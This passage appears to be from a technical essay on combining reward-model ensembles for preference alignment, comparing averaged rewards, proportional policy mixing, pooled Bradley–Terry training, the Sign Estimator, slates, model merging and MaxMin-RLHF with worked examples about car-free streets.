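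Maximising the worst-off group's score fails this requirement. With b = 0.7, the lowest scores for A, B and C are 0, 0.7 and 0, so B wins. If we add 1 to every score in r₂, the lowest scores become 1, 0.7 and 0, so A wins, although nobody's choices have changed. The theorem does not determine the weights, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

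The first premise is the weakest. Suppose we double the scores in r₂, again with b = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The minority still ranks every pair the same way, and the mixture is still about 60 to 40. But the averaged policy switches from producing A 84 per cent of the time to producing C 86 per cent of the time.

A defender of averaging can reply that the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale, because a lead of 1 always means the same odds of choosing one response over another. That is true, but those odds measure how consistently a person chooses. A careful annotator with mild views can have larger leads than a distracted one who cares a great deal. And an ensemble fitted for pairwise calibration doesn't have even this scale, since calibration depends only on how each member orders the responses. (Some ways of combining policies avoid the problem by ignoring the scale of the rewards.)

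A second objection is that averaging silences minorities, but whether it does depends on how strongly they feel. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90 per cent of people slightly prefer one response to another, scoring them 1 and 0.5, while the other 10 per cent find the first response offensive and score them −10 and 0.5. The mean scores are −0.1 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, the averaged policy gives the first response about once in 400 requests, while the mixture gives it 89 per cent of the time. Averaging protects the minority here because it takes account of how strong their preferences are, whereas mixing weights each group's policy only by the group's size.

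A strong preference isn't always a good reason to give someone more influence, though. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators also have a reason to exaggerate their scores if they know the developer will average them.

Raising β isn't a satisfactory way to represent the minority either. With b = 0.3 and β = 0.49, the averaged policy produces A and C in the ratio 60 to 40, but it also produces B about a quarter of the time, and neither group likes B much.

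### The argument for mixing

The case for mixing starts from the claim that, when people legitimately disagree on a question, each view should appear among the model's answers as often as people hold it. Drawing policies in proportion to their weights achieves this if β is small and each member's top response represents the view of the people behind it. The argument doesn't require comparing one group's reward points with another's, and a group gains nothing by exaggerating its preferences, because a member's influence can't exceed its weight.

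Mixing the policies also fits a common intuition about fairness. Suppose two groups of equal size want opposite things and no compromise is possible. A weighted sum of utilities gives the same score to always siding with one group as to tossing a coin each time, but most people would think the coin is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

The most serious objection to mixing policies is that it loses compromises. With b = 0.7, both groups would vote to replace the mixture with the averaged policy, so it is hard to see how the mixture is fair to either. A defender can say that the goal is proportional representation, regardless of people's average reward. That defence works for some uses. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling by weight mainly for creative work, such as writing stories, where varied output is valuable in itself. The defence is much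 less convincing when a resident asks once for advice on car-free streets.

A second objection is that the mixture's proportions may be wrong. Pairwise votes don't determine first choices, so the proportions depend partly on which calibrated ensemble training happened to produce.

I would therefore expect neither method to suit every prompt — but the two failures are not equally easy to detect.

A developer can look for compromises that mixing misses by checking for responses that score well with every ensemble member but almost never come out of the mixture. No similar check shows whether two groups' reward scales are comparable, as averaging assumes. Mixing is therefore the safer default for an ensemble fitted only to votes, and the developer can add a search for compromises.

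### When the members are guesses about one reward

The conflict disappears if the ensemble represents uncertainty. Suppose everyone in the city wants the same thing, but the developer doesn't know whether r₁ or r₂ describes it. The weight of 0.6 is then the probability that r₁ is correct. A policy's expected reward is the average of r̄ over its responses, so the averaged-reward policy has the highest expected objective, whatever the scores are.

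With b = 0.3 and a very small β, averaging the rewards always produces A, which has a 60 per cent chance of being the best response. Mixing the policies produces the best response only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. Averaging doesn't leave a minority worse off as it did before, because the 40 per cent is now the chance that A is not the best response, rather than a group of people.

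Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers a probability distribution over reward functions from observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that the policy with the lowest expected loss under this distribution is the optimal policy for the mean reward. Researchers rely on similar reasoning when they average several reward models to limit over-optimisation. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models, but not errors they share.

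More data can help to distinguish uncertainty from disagreement, because it reduces only the uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a method for handling disagreement. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The spread is meant to capture *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. Even unlimited data would not reduce this spread to zero.

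A test of the method used a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model was not told which was which. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

The team also tried scoring each response by the bottom end of its reward distribution, which deliberately lets low rewards veto a response. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. With one version of the method, scoring by the bottom end cut this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. When one side of a disagreement is about safety, a developer probably won't want either a plain average or a proportional mixture.

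Real ensembles contain both uncertainty and disagreement, because their reward models differ in both random seed and the views they represent. A sensible procedure would be to train each member with several seeds, put the scores on a common scale, average them across that member's seeds, and then decide whether to average the rewards or mix the policies across members.

### What pooled comparisons reward

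Most developers have no ensemble and fit one Bradley–Terry reward to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count rather than by their mean reward.

The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. For every response y, the fitted scores must satisfy

average over y′ of σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = average over y′ of the share who prefer y to y′.

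The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count gets a higher score.

For car-free streets, suppose every vote follows the voter's group ranking. A then wins 60 per cent of the votes against either alternative, B wins 40 per cent against A and 60 per cent against C, and C wins 40 per cent against either. The Borda counts are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27. At β = 0.1, a policy trained on these scores produces A 93 per cent of the time. This result doesn't depend on b, so it holds even at b = 0.7, where B has the highest mean reward.

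Noise in people's choices can bring the two rankings closer together. If each person chose according to the Bradley–Terry model with these scores, B would come first at b = 0.7, as it does by mean reward. The curve σ is nearly straight around zero, so small leads affect vote shares almost in proportion to their size. The rankings diverge when some people's leads are large, because once a person is certain to vote for a response, a larger lead doesn't change their vote.

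The Borda count can also rank a compromise first when the mean doesn't. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups judging summaries. The first scores long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second scores short ones 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third scores medium ones 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have a mean score of 4/3, against 1 for medium ones. Medium summaries still have the highest Borda count, though they win only 50.3 per cent of the votes against either alternative.

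The Borda count also does not always follow the majority, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. If 60 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, a majority prefers A to each of the others. B still has a higher Borda count than A, because everyone prefers B to C.

The result also depends on which responses the developer puts in the dataset, even with unlimited votes, while the optimal policy for the mean reward doesn't. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two. To see how common this is, they estimated rewards for groups of different political leanings from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136.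 These figures are rough because they treat everyone of the same political leaning as having the same reward function.

### Why anonymous votes can't reveal the mean

No fitting method can recover the mean reward from the same data. In the car-free streets example, if people vote consistently, b = 0.7 and b = 0.3 produce identical votes, but B has the highest mean reward in the first case and A in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result for consistent voters, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to people who choose with some randomness.

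One of their proofs works by dilution. It starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 100, and adds enough indifferent people that the original population makes up 1 per cent of the total. The mean rewards are unchanged, but 99 per cent of the votes are now coin tosses. With larger multipliers, the votes come as close as we like to an even split on every pair, whatever the mean ranking was, so an algorithm that sees only votes has almost no information about that ranking.

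Anonymous comparisons therefore determine neither the first choices required for mixing nor the mean required for averaging. Knowing something about who voted helps with the mean. If the same person judges two comparisons, a developer can estimate how much people's leads vary and use that estimate to correct part of the error in DPO.

Shirali and colleagues also show how to recover the mean exactly when the types are equally common and a member of every type judges every pair. Their method keeps only unanimous votes. If A leads B by dᵤ for type u, the chance that all types choose A, divided by the chance that all choose B, is exp(Σ dᵤ), because σ(d)/σ(−d) = exp(d). The log of this ratio is the sum of the leads, and dividing it by the number of types gives their mean.

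With more than three types, any loss function of this kind that trains the policy directly and gets the mean right must discard every disagreement, which seems wasteful. The alternative is to fit a reward to each type and average the rewards, which again gives the developer an ensemble, this time with known types.

The gain in their language-model experiment was modest. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on votes from three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary reward training on anonymous votes agreed with the true mean on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and training on unanimous votes raised this to 93.9 per cent. With DPO, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent. To get a unanimous vote on every pair, the team polled the simulated types repeatedly until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

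### Estimating the mean from majorities

Aouad and colleagues instead add an assumption about the population. They first describe the bias in standard training more precisely, for rewards that are linear in a response's features. If the differences in features between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of people's preferences, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who picks response A from a pair 60 per cent of the time has a variance of 0.24 on that pair, compared with 0.01 for someone who picks it 99 per cent of the time.

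The paper overstates the problem when it concludes that training ignores the most decided people in the limit. A decided person's weight is small, but it multiplies stronger preferences, and under the paper's own assumption the product levels off instead of vanishing. If one person's leads have a standard deviation of 1 and another's are ten times as large, the second person has about 1.9 times the influence of the first, where a true mean would give ten times as much. A hundredfold difference barely raises that figure.

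The proposed remedy, the Sign Estimator, assumes that for each pair of responses, the difference in reward varies symmetrically across people around its mean. Under that assumption, the response most people choose also has the higher mean reward. A developer can then train the reward model to agree with as many individual votes as possible instead of fitting the vote shares. This changes only the loss function and doesn't require knowing who cast each vote. The method recovers the ranking of responses by mean reward but not the scale of those rewards, so the developer still has to choose β some other way.

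The team tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people. It gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, summaries of real people's survey answers and asked how likely each person was to prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs. It then fitted a reward to each simulated person, so it knew the true mean. The Sign Estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true mean preferences from 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs the two ranked differently from about 13 per cent to under 8. It also did better than a method that sorted people into two, three or five types. The summary of the ICML 2026 version, *The Sign Estimator*, also reports better predictions on real human-feedback datasets.

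These simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method has some tolerance. But on average, two of them differed by only 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a given answer, which suggests they were spread around a common view more than they were split into camps.

The assumption fails when the camps are unequal. For car-free streets with b = 0.7, A leads B by 0.3 for the majority and trails by 0.7 for the minority. The mean lead is −0.1, but the Sign Estimator would rank A first because 60 per cent prefer it. The Sign Estimator also fails on the example that Aouad and colleagues use to criticise standard training, in which 70 per cent of people mildly prefer a response that the other 30 per cent strongly oppose. If the response leads by 1 for the 70 per cent and trails by 10 for the rest, it wins 51 per cent of the votes, and both standard training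 and the Sign Estimator choose it although its mean lead is −2.3.

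## Using the separate policies: sampling, selecting, showing several, merging

A developer who has trained one policy on each reward in an ensemble still has to decide how to use those policies to answer a user's prompt. Halpern and colleagues suggest sampling a policy by weight, selecting one for the user, or showing several answers. The developer can also merge the policies into one. Sampling and selecting each give the user one view. Showing several answers is safer on contested questions, while merging can find compromises but loses the range of views. The evidence for all four options comes from related systems, not from calibrated ensembles.

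### How long a draw should last

A policy sampled in proportion to its weight can answer a single request, a whole conversation or all of a user's requests. Suppose π₁, with weight 0.6, always argues for car-free streets, and π₂, with weight 0.4, always argues for keeping current access. The table shows how often two answers come from different policies.

| The developer draws once per | Two answers in one conversation | Two conversations with one user |
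|---|---|---|
| User | 0% | 0% |
| Conversation | 0% | 48% |
| Response | 48% | 48% |

Drawing a policy separately for each response can make a conversation badly inconsistent. A resident who asks for the strongest reason behind the first answer has a 40 to 60 per cent chance of getting a reply from a policy that would have given a conflicting first answer.

Drawing one policy for each user avoids contradictions but ties the user to one viewpoint. If residents split 60 to 40 on a question, as the policies do, and policies are assigned regardless of residents' opinions, 48 per cent of residents get a policy that disagrees with them every time they ask. A member of a calibrated ensemble may also combine opinions that few real people hold together, and a user permanently assigned that policy could keep encountering the combination.

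Drawing per conversation is therefore a sensible default. It keeps each exchange consistent, and people who come back may hear another view.

### Drawing a policy at every token

Language models produce text one token at a time, so a developer could also combine the policies at each token. To reproduce the mixture exactly, the weights have to change as the text grows. Under the mixture, the probability that a response begins with the text s is Σⱼ αⱼ πⱼ(s). Dividing the probability of s followed by the token v by the probability of s gives

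P(v | s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · πⱼ(v | s), where wⱼ = αⱼ πⱼ(s) / Σᵢ αᵢ πᵢ(s).

The weights wⱼ follow Bayes' rule, with the text so far as evidence about which policy is generating it. Suppose the weights start at 0.6 and 0.4, and the response opens with words that have a probability of 0.9 under π₁ and 0.1 under π₂. The products are 0.54 and 0.04, which normalize to new weights of 0.93 and 0.07. After a few more words that distinguish the policies, one policy has nearly all the weight.

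By the same rule, drawing one policy for a whole conversation is equivalent to drawing again for each response, provided the weights account for the model's earlier responses. The user's messages don't change the weights, because the user's reaction to a given text doesn't depend on which policy wrote it.

Keeping the weights fixed at 0.6 and 0.4 produces a different distribution. After the opening above, π₂ would supply 40 per cent of the next token's probability instead of 7 per cent, even though it would rarely have written that opening. The response can then contradict itself. Suppose the policies disagree at five points in a response, and each keeps arguing its own side regardless of the preceding text. Only 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9 per cent, of responses would follow one policy throughout. The rest would argue for car-free streets in one sentence and against them in another. Real policies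 often stay consistent with the preceding text, which makes contradictions less likely, but the developer can't count on this.

There is little reason to mix the policies token by token when the aim is to sample. Drawing one policy at the start and using it for the whole response gives the same distribution of responses, without having to run every policy on every token to update the weights correctly.

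### What sampling by weight achieves

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test in *Modular Pluralism*. They fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each of these "community" models generates a comment on a prompt, and a larger model answers with those comments as input. To match a population, for each comment the larger model produces a distribution over the possible answers, and the system averages these distributions, weighting each by its community's share of the population.

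The team compared the results with survey answers from several countries. The average Jensen–Shannon distance from a country's answers fell from 0.435 to 0.316 for ChatGPT and from 0.322 to 0.286 for the aligned 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Some of this gain may come simply from making the answers more spread out. An average of several distributions is usually more spread out than its parts, and survey answers are spread out too. ChatGPT's unaligned counterpart had a distance of 0.360 without any community models, and Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage of unaligned models partly to their less certain answers. None of the three baselines makes ChatGPT's own answers less certain by the same amount as the averaging does, which would have been a useful control.

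The choice of communities also limited the gain. The distance fell by 25.8 per cent for the United States but only 9.3 per cent for Nigeria, and most of the training text was American or Western. No choice of weights can add a view that is missing from the pool of models, but keeping the models separate makes such gaps easier to fill. Adding a model trained on text about African culture reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7 per cent without worsening the results for unrelated communities. An equivalent model for Asia reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2 per cent.

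These results concern the distribution over many answers. Someone who asks for advice once still sees only one view, so the earlier objection to using sampling for advice still applies.

### Selecting a policy for the user

Halpern and colleagues suggest choosing, for each prompt, the policy whose persona or description best matches a preference the user has stated. The intended uses are personal assistants, text in a company's house style, and safety rules that differ between groups. The developer doesn't have to fine-tune a model for every user.

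The members of a calibrated ensemble come without descriptions. One solution is to ask the user to choose between a few pairs of responses and update the weights by Bayes' rule, as for tokens. Suppose people whom r₂ represents pick the pro-access response 80 per cent of the time, and people whom r₁ represents pick it 20 per cent of the time. If a user picks the pro-access response once, the probability that r₂ is the better match rises from 40 to 73 per cent, and after three such choices it is 98 per cent. An ensemble with more members, or members that differ on many topics, would need more choices.

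Feng and colleagues tested a version in which the larger model reads all six comments and picks the one that best reflects a stated attribute, such as a political party. They used American survey questions and counted an answer as correct if it was the most common one among people with that attribute. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 56.4 per cent, and Llama 2's from 44.8 to 50.8 per cent. When a baseline instead routed each query to a single community model before any of them had written a comment, ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 46.0 per cent. Using a single community model doesn't help unless it is a good match for the query, and here finding the better match required running all six.

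Selection is necessary because a policy trained for one set of priorities can serve another badly. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a version of this for users whose objective is a weighted sum of a response's scores on several criteria. If two weightings have different best responses and β is small enough, a policy trained for one weighting does strictly worse on the other than a system that learns the user's weighting before picking a response. Gans calls this loss a "capability tax".

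The car-free streets example shows both the size of the loss and a limit of selection. Here r₁ and r₂ are the two criteria, the compromise scores b = 0.7 on both, and β = 0.1. A user who cares only about r₂ gets an average score of 0.03 from π₁ and 0.99 from π₂, so selecting π₂ solves the problem. A user who weights the criteria equally gets 0.51 from either policy, while the compromise would score 0.7, so neither policy suits this user.

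Gans's comparison favours late choice because it assumes an ideal system that can search all the reference policy's responses, and it ignores the time and computation this would take. A real system could come close in this example: picking the best of eight responses from the reference policy would give the balanced user 0.69. But the example has only three possible responses, and good ones may be much rarer in open-ended text. Gans accepts that building the preference into the model can be better when a system has time to draw only a few samples. Training also has an advantage when the objective is stable and the reward is accurate.

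### Echo chambers

People who always get the policy that matches their opinions may rarely encounter other views. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation. They present the small size of their ensembles as a safeguard, because a handful of policies can't adapt to every individual.

I doubt this is much of a safeguard. A small ensemble limits how finely a system can tailor its answers, but not how extreme they are. With b = 0.7 and β = 0.1, π₁ generates an argument for broad expansion 95 per cent of the time. A resident who leans slightly towards expansion would get the same answers as a committed campaigner, whereas a larger ensemble might include a more moderate policy.

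Halpern and colleagues argue the point without testing it, but there is some evidence of narrowing in ordinary models. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form responses into separate claims and measures how many of them a model's answer covers. Coverage fell systematically when the model had information about the user's beliefs. This doesn't show that users' opinions became narrower, but selecting a policy is riskier when the model already adjusts its answers to the user's beliefs. A developer could reduce the risk by selecting a policy again for each prompt and showing the other policies' answers alongside.

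### Showing several answers

The system can query every policy instead of choosing one for the user. It can then present the answers as a slate, or pass them to a model that distils them into a single statement. Halpern and colleagues recommend the slate for open-ended advice, policy deliberation and brainstorming.

A slate shows which views exist but not how common they are. A question that splits people 95 to 5 produces the same two entries as one that splits them 60 to 40. Printing the weights beside the entries would help only if each weight matched the share of people who rank that entry first, which pairwise votes can't guarantee.

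A slate can also leave out the answer that most people would accept. With b = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the compromise appears on a two-policy slate only about 9 per cent of the time, because each policy rarely produces it. Distillation has an advantage here, because a model that distils the two answers could propose the compromise.

Distillation loses material, though. In *Modular Pluralism*, the larger model summarises the community models' comments into one response. Using an automatic check, Feng and colleagues found that the response reflected 51.2 per cent of the comments on average. About a third of its sentences contained something in none of the comments. The losses didn't differ significantly between left and right, but comments from models trained on social media were reflected more often than those from models trained on news (57.7 against 44.7 per cent).

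Even so, the summaries covered more values than the alternatives did. Measured against a list of values relevant to each situation, the method's coverage was 27.8 per cent higher than the best baseline's for one main model and 50.3 per cent higher for the other. These are relative gains from a low base. The summaries reflected about 15 per cent of the listed values with Llama 2 and 29 per cent with ChatGPT.

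### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, later asked people directly whether they felt represented. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the census by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions about politics and values, voted on other people's answers, and rated how well the responses of eight language models represented their own view. The team grouped participants by their votes. A response covers a group if the group's members rate it at least 4 out of 5 on average, and a model's score is the average share of groups it covers.

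The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. A response that covered exactly one group per question would score 0.17. When larger groups counted for more, seven of the eight models scored worse than a response that covered only the largest group on each question, which would score 0.52. Rankings also depended on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions and second to last on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others.

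When the eight models are pooled, so that a group counts as covered if any of the eight responses covers it, the score rises to 0.69. This is the most relevant result for a slate. It suggests that several answers can represent far more people than one, though it overstates the gain. Each question had about 60 participants in seven to ten groups, so a typical group had around eight members. With eight models, each small group had eight chances to give an average rating of 4, and some would have done so by luck. Nobody rated the eight responses together, and a person who finds their view in only one of them may not feel well represented.

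Newer models don't seem to have closed the gap. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* used an adapted version of this benchmark with a language model as the judge, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the human ratings. GPT-5.4 scored 0.44 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and a rebuilt version of *Modular Pluralism* scored 0.39.

Coverage is also only half of what a good slate needs. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with *validity*. If O_H is the set of views that people support and O_M is the set that the model presents, then

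coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H| and validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|.

A slate that lists the three positions people hold on car-free streets, plus three that nobody holds, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 0.5. Optimising coverage alone encourages this kind of padding. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* found that without the part of the reward that penalised repetition, the model's responses kept growing longer during training. Coverage barely changed, but more of the perspectives duplicated one another.

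A slate also can't include responses that none of its policies will produce. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that language models will argue for, found that most models wouldn't or couldn't argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that are economically right-wing and socially liberal. Developers may intend the first gap, but the second excludes an outlook that is mainstream in many countries. The range has widened in at least one family of models, Meta's Llama, whose successive versions cover up to half of the political space. If every policy in an ensemble starts from a reference model with such a gap, training on different rewards is unlikely to fill it, because a reward can only reweight responses that the reference model already produces. The community models avoid part of this problem by learning from text written by people with different views.

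### Merging by token probabilities

Merging replaces the separate answers with one answer from a merged policy, and the developer can choose the weights when the request arrives. Merging helps users whose priorities lie between those of the ensemble's members. In the example above, the equally weighted geometric mean of π₁ and π₂ produces the compromise 79 per cent of the time, and the balanced user's average score rises from 0.51 to 0.66.

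The multi-objective decoding method of Shi and colleagues only approximates this geometric mean, because the exact rule contains another factor besides the product of token probabilities. The next token v after the text s should have a probability proportional to

Πⱼ πⱼ(v | s)^αⱼ · S(s, v), where S(s, v) = Σ Πⱼ πⱼ(continuation | s, v)^αⱼ, summed over all continuations.

The factor S measures how similar the policies' continuations would be. It is 1 if they would all continue in the same way and close to 0 if their continuations would be entirely different. Token-level decoding leaves S out because calculating it would require considering every possible continuation.

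Suppose two policies have equal weights, and each starts with a general opening 60 per cent of the time and with the words "A compromise" 40 per cent of the time. After the general opening, π₁ produces an argument for expansion 99 per cent of the time and π₂ produces one against it 99 per cent of the time, so S is about 0.2. After "A compromise", their distributions are identical, so S is 1. The exact merged policy produces the compromise 77 per cent of the time. Multiplying token probabilities produces it only 40 per cent of the time, and picking the most likely token at each step never does. Merging token by token can therefore miss the compromises that make averaging attractive.

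Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token from a distribution over whole responses may degrade the output. They suggest that scoring longer stretches of text would help. Their theory also leaves out the errors that arise when a neural network only approximates the optimal policy.

Objectives become harder to combine as their number grows. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that adjusts the weights for each block of text to protect whichever objective is scoring worst. The experiment used up to ten values, such as rights and duties, as objectives. The method beat equal weighting throughout, but the lowest score fell under both as objectives were added. An ensemble with many members may have the same problem.

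### Merging by model weights

A developer can instead average the networks' parameters. Ramé and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name *rewarded soups*. The developer fine-tunes one network per reward from the same starting point, then uses the parameters Σⱼ αⱼ θⱼ, where θⱼ is the list of parameters of network j. The result is one network of the usual size.

Averaging the policies' parameters to make a "soup" approximates the previous method. If fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little, the network's outputs change almost in proportion to the movement, so averaging the parameters nearly averages the outputs. These outputs (before the step that turns them into probabilities) are log-probabilities plus a constant, so averaging them is the same as taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A soup therefore omits the factor S, as the previous method does, and adds an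 error because it averages the outputs only approximately.

That error grows with the distance the networks have moved. For example, suppose a toy network has two parameters, u and v, and picks response A over B with log-odds u × v. It starts at (1, 1). If one reward moves it to (1.1, 1) and another to (1, 1.1), both resulting networks have log-odds of 1.1. Averaging their parameters gives (1.05, 1.05) and log-odds of 1.1025, an error of only 0.0025. If the rewards instead move it to (3, 1) and (1, 3), both networks have log-odds of 3 and pick A 95 per cent of the time. Averaging their parameters gives (2, 2), which has log-odds of 4 and picks A 98 per cent of the time. In other networks, averaging can make the log-odds too low instead.

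Parameter averaging is thus most reliable when the policies have stayed close to the reference, and least reliable when they were trained with a small β and so behave very differently from one another. A developer can only find out whether the merged model behaves as intended by testing it at several weightings.

### Storage and serving costs

The four uses put different demands on the hardware. The table compares them for k policies of the same size.

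| Use | Models that run per request | Text they generate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, or selecting in advance | 1 | One response |
| Slate | k | k responses |
| Distilled statement | k, plus a summariser | k responses and a summary |
| Mixing token probabilities | k, at every token | One response |
| Averaging parameters | 1 | One response |

Halpern and colleagues give storage and querying as practical reasons to keep ensembles small. Eight full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 128 gigabytes. Storage is the easier problem, because low-rank adaptation lets the developer keep one copy of the original model and store a small correction for each policy. Feng and colleagues used this technique for their community models. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so eight corrections add about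 6 per cent to the storage for that matrix.

Reducing the computation needed to run the models is harder. Feng and colleagues argue that several 7-billion-parameter models add little computation to that of a main model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Six of them have 42 billion parameters in total, about a fifth as many as a 200-billion-parameter model but more than three times as many as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that the team tested. The argument also doesn't apply to a reward ensemble, where each policy is normally as large as the main model. A slate of eight answers then takes roughly eight times the computation of one, though the policies can run in parallel.

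Published timings are of little help with this comparison. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* reports that its method takes less than 4.5 per cent longer per token than similar decoding methods, but those methods already require more computation than ordinary generation.

### When a neutral answer is better

Sampling needs the fewest resources of these options, but it is a poor choice for highly contested questions, where Halpern and colleagues themselves often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal. Suppose people divide 60 to 40 on abortion and a company's assistant samples its answers in that proportion. Two people who ask the same question may get opposite advice from the same product. Each has reason to think that the company has taken a side, because neither can see that the answers match the 60 to 40 split over thousands of conversations.

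A neutral answer treats everyone alike, but it can be a refusal, a middle position or an account of the main views. A middle position still favours one view over the others. In the car-free streets example with b = 0.3, neither group likes the compromise much, so an assistant that always recommended it would please hardly anyone.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in real models. They compared their scores on the political questions with an earlier study's ratings of political slant, and the models that people saw as more neutral tended to represent fewer viewpoints (correlation −0.41). This is weak evidence, because with only seven models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a third of the time. The proposed explanation, that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views, is still plausible.

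For a person who wants advice on a contested question, an account of the main positions is usually better than a sampled answer or a compromise. The system still has to recognise which questions are contested, and it can't do that from the ensemble alone. People may split 60 to 40 over the best ending for a story as well as over abortion, but a one-sided answer does much harm only in the second case. Somebody has to decide which topics call for an account of the main positions, and people will disagree about that too.

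## Combining the policies by a fairness rule

A developer who merges policies has to choose weights, and can set them by population share. Another approach is to define a fair outcome for the groups behind the rewards, then search for the policy that comes closest to it. The best-known rule of this kind maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Others minimise the largest loss to any group, or compare how each group ranks the possible policies. Where a good compromise exists, most of these rules select it, provided the search isn't limited to mixtures of existing policies. Where none exists, the rules select different policies, and choosing between the rules is a value judgement.

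In the car-free streets example with b = 0.7 and β = 0.1, drawing π₁ and π₂ with equal probability gives each group an average reward of about 0.51. Always recommending exemptions (B) would give each group 0.70. The untrained reference policy also does better than the mixture, at 0.57, because it produces B a third of the time. Changing the mixture's weights doesn't help, because neither trained policy produces B often.

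### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the egalitarian rule from social choice theory to language models. Their policy maximises

min over groups u of (average of rᵤ under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The method starts with a guess at the number of groups and gives each group a reward model. It assigns every annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains a single policy, at each step finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the policy to raise that group's reward.

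The paper motivates this with what it calls an impossibility result for training on a single reward. The *alignment gap* for group u is the difference, on that group's own objective, between its optimal policy and the policy trained on everyone's pooled votes. The theorem states that this gap is at least

[ λ / (64β²L) ] · ε(1 − ηᵤ) / D².

Here ηᵤ is the group's share of the population, and λ, L and D are constants that depend on the reward features and the training objective. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choices. The bound is therefore larger for a small group with unusual preferences. Its exact form is doubtful, because the proof sketch squares an earlier bound proportional to ε(1 − ηᵤ), but ε(1 − ηᵤ) appears in the theorem only to the first power.

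The term "impossibility" is also too strong. By the shortfall identity, any policy's gap for a group is β times its KL divergence from that group's optimal policy. If two groups have different optimal policies, any single policy, including the max-min policy, leaves a gap for at least one of them. In the example, if everyone votes consistently, a policy trained on pooled votes has a gap of 0.002 for the majority and 0.93 for the minority. The max-min policy has a gap of 0.28 for each. The case for max-min depends on preferring its division of losses to that of the pooled policy, and the theorem doesn't address which is better.

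The max-min policy is an averaged-reward policy with specially chosen weights. The lowest of several groups' rewards equals the lowest weighted average of them over all possible weights. Since the objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, by the minimax theorem we can choose the weights first. The max-min policy is then the averaged-reward policy for the weights that make the highest achievable score as low as possible. In the example these weights are 0.5 and 0.5, so the max-min policy is the equally weighted merge described earlier, which produces B 79 per cent of the time.

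This calculation doesn't use population shares, so the answer would be the same if the minority were 1 per cent of residents. That protects small groups, but it equally protects a handful of annotators with harmful views, or a cluster that exists only because of noise.

The rule also needs rewards that are comparable between groups, and a group can gain by seeming worse off. Suppose β is very small, so that the max-min policy always produces B. If the minority halves all its scores, the policy instead produces C 41 per cent of the time and B the rest. The minority's true reward rises from 0.70 to 0.82, and the majority's falls to 0.41.

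The experiments used models that are now old. In one experiment, 80 per cent of simulated annotators wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 per cent wanted short ones. GPT-2 trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

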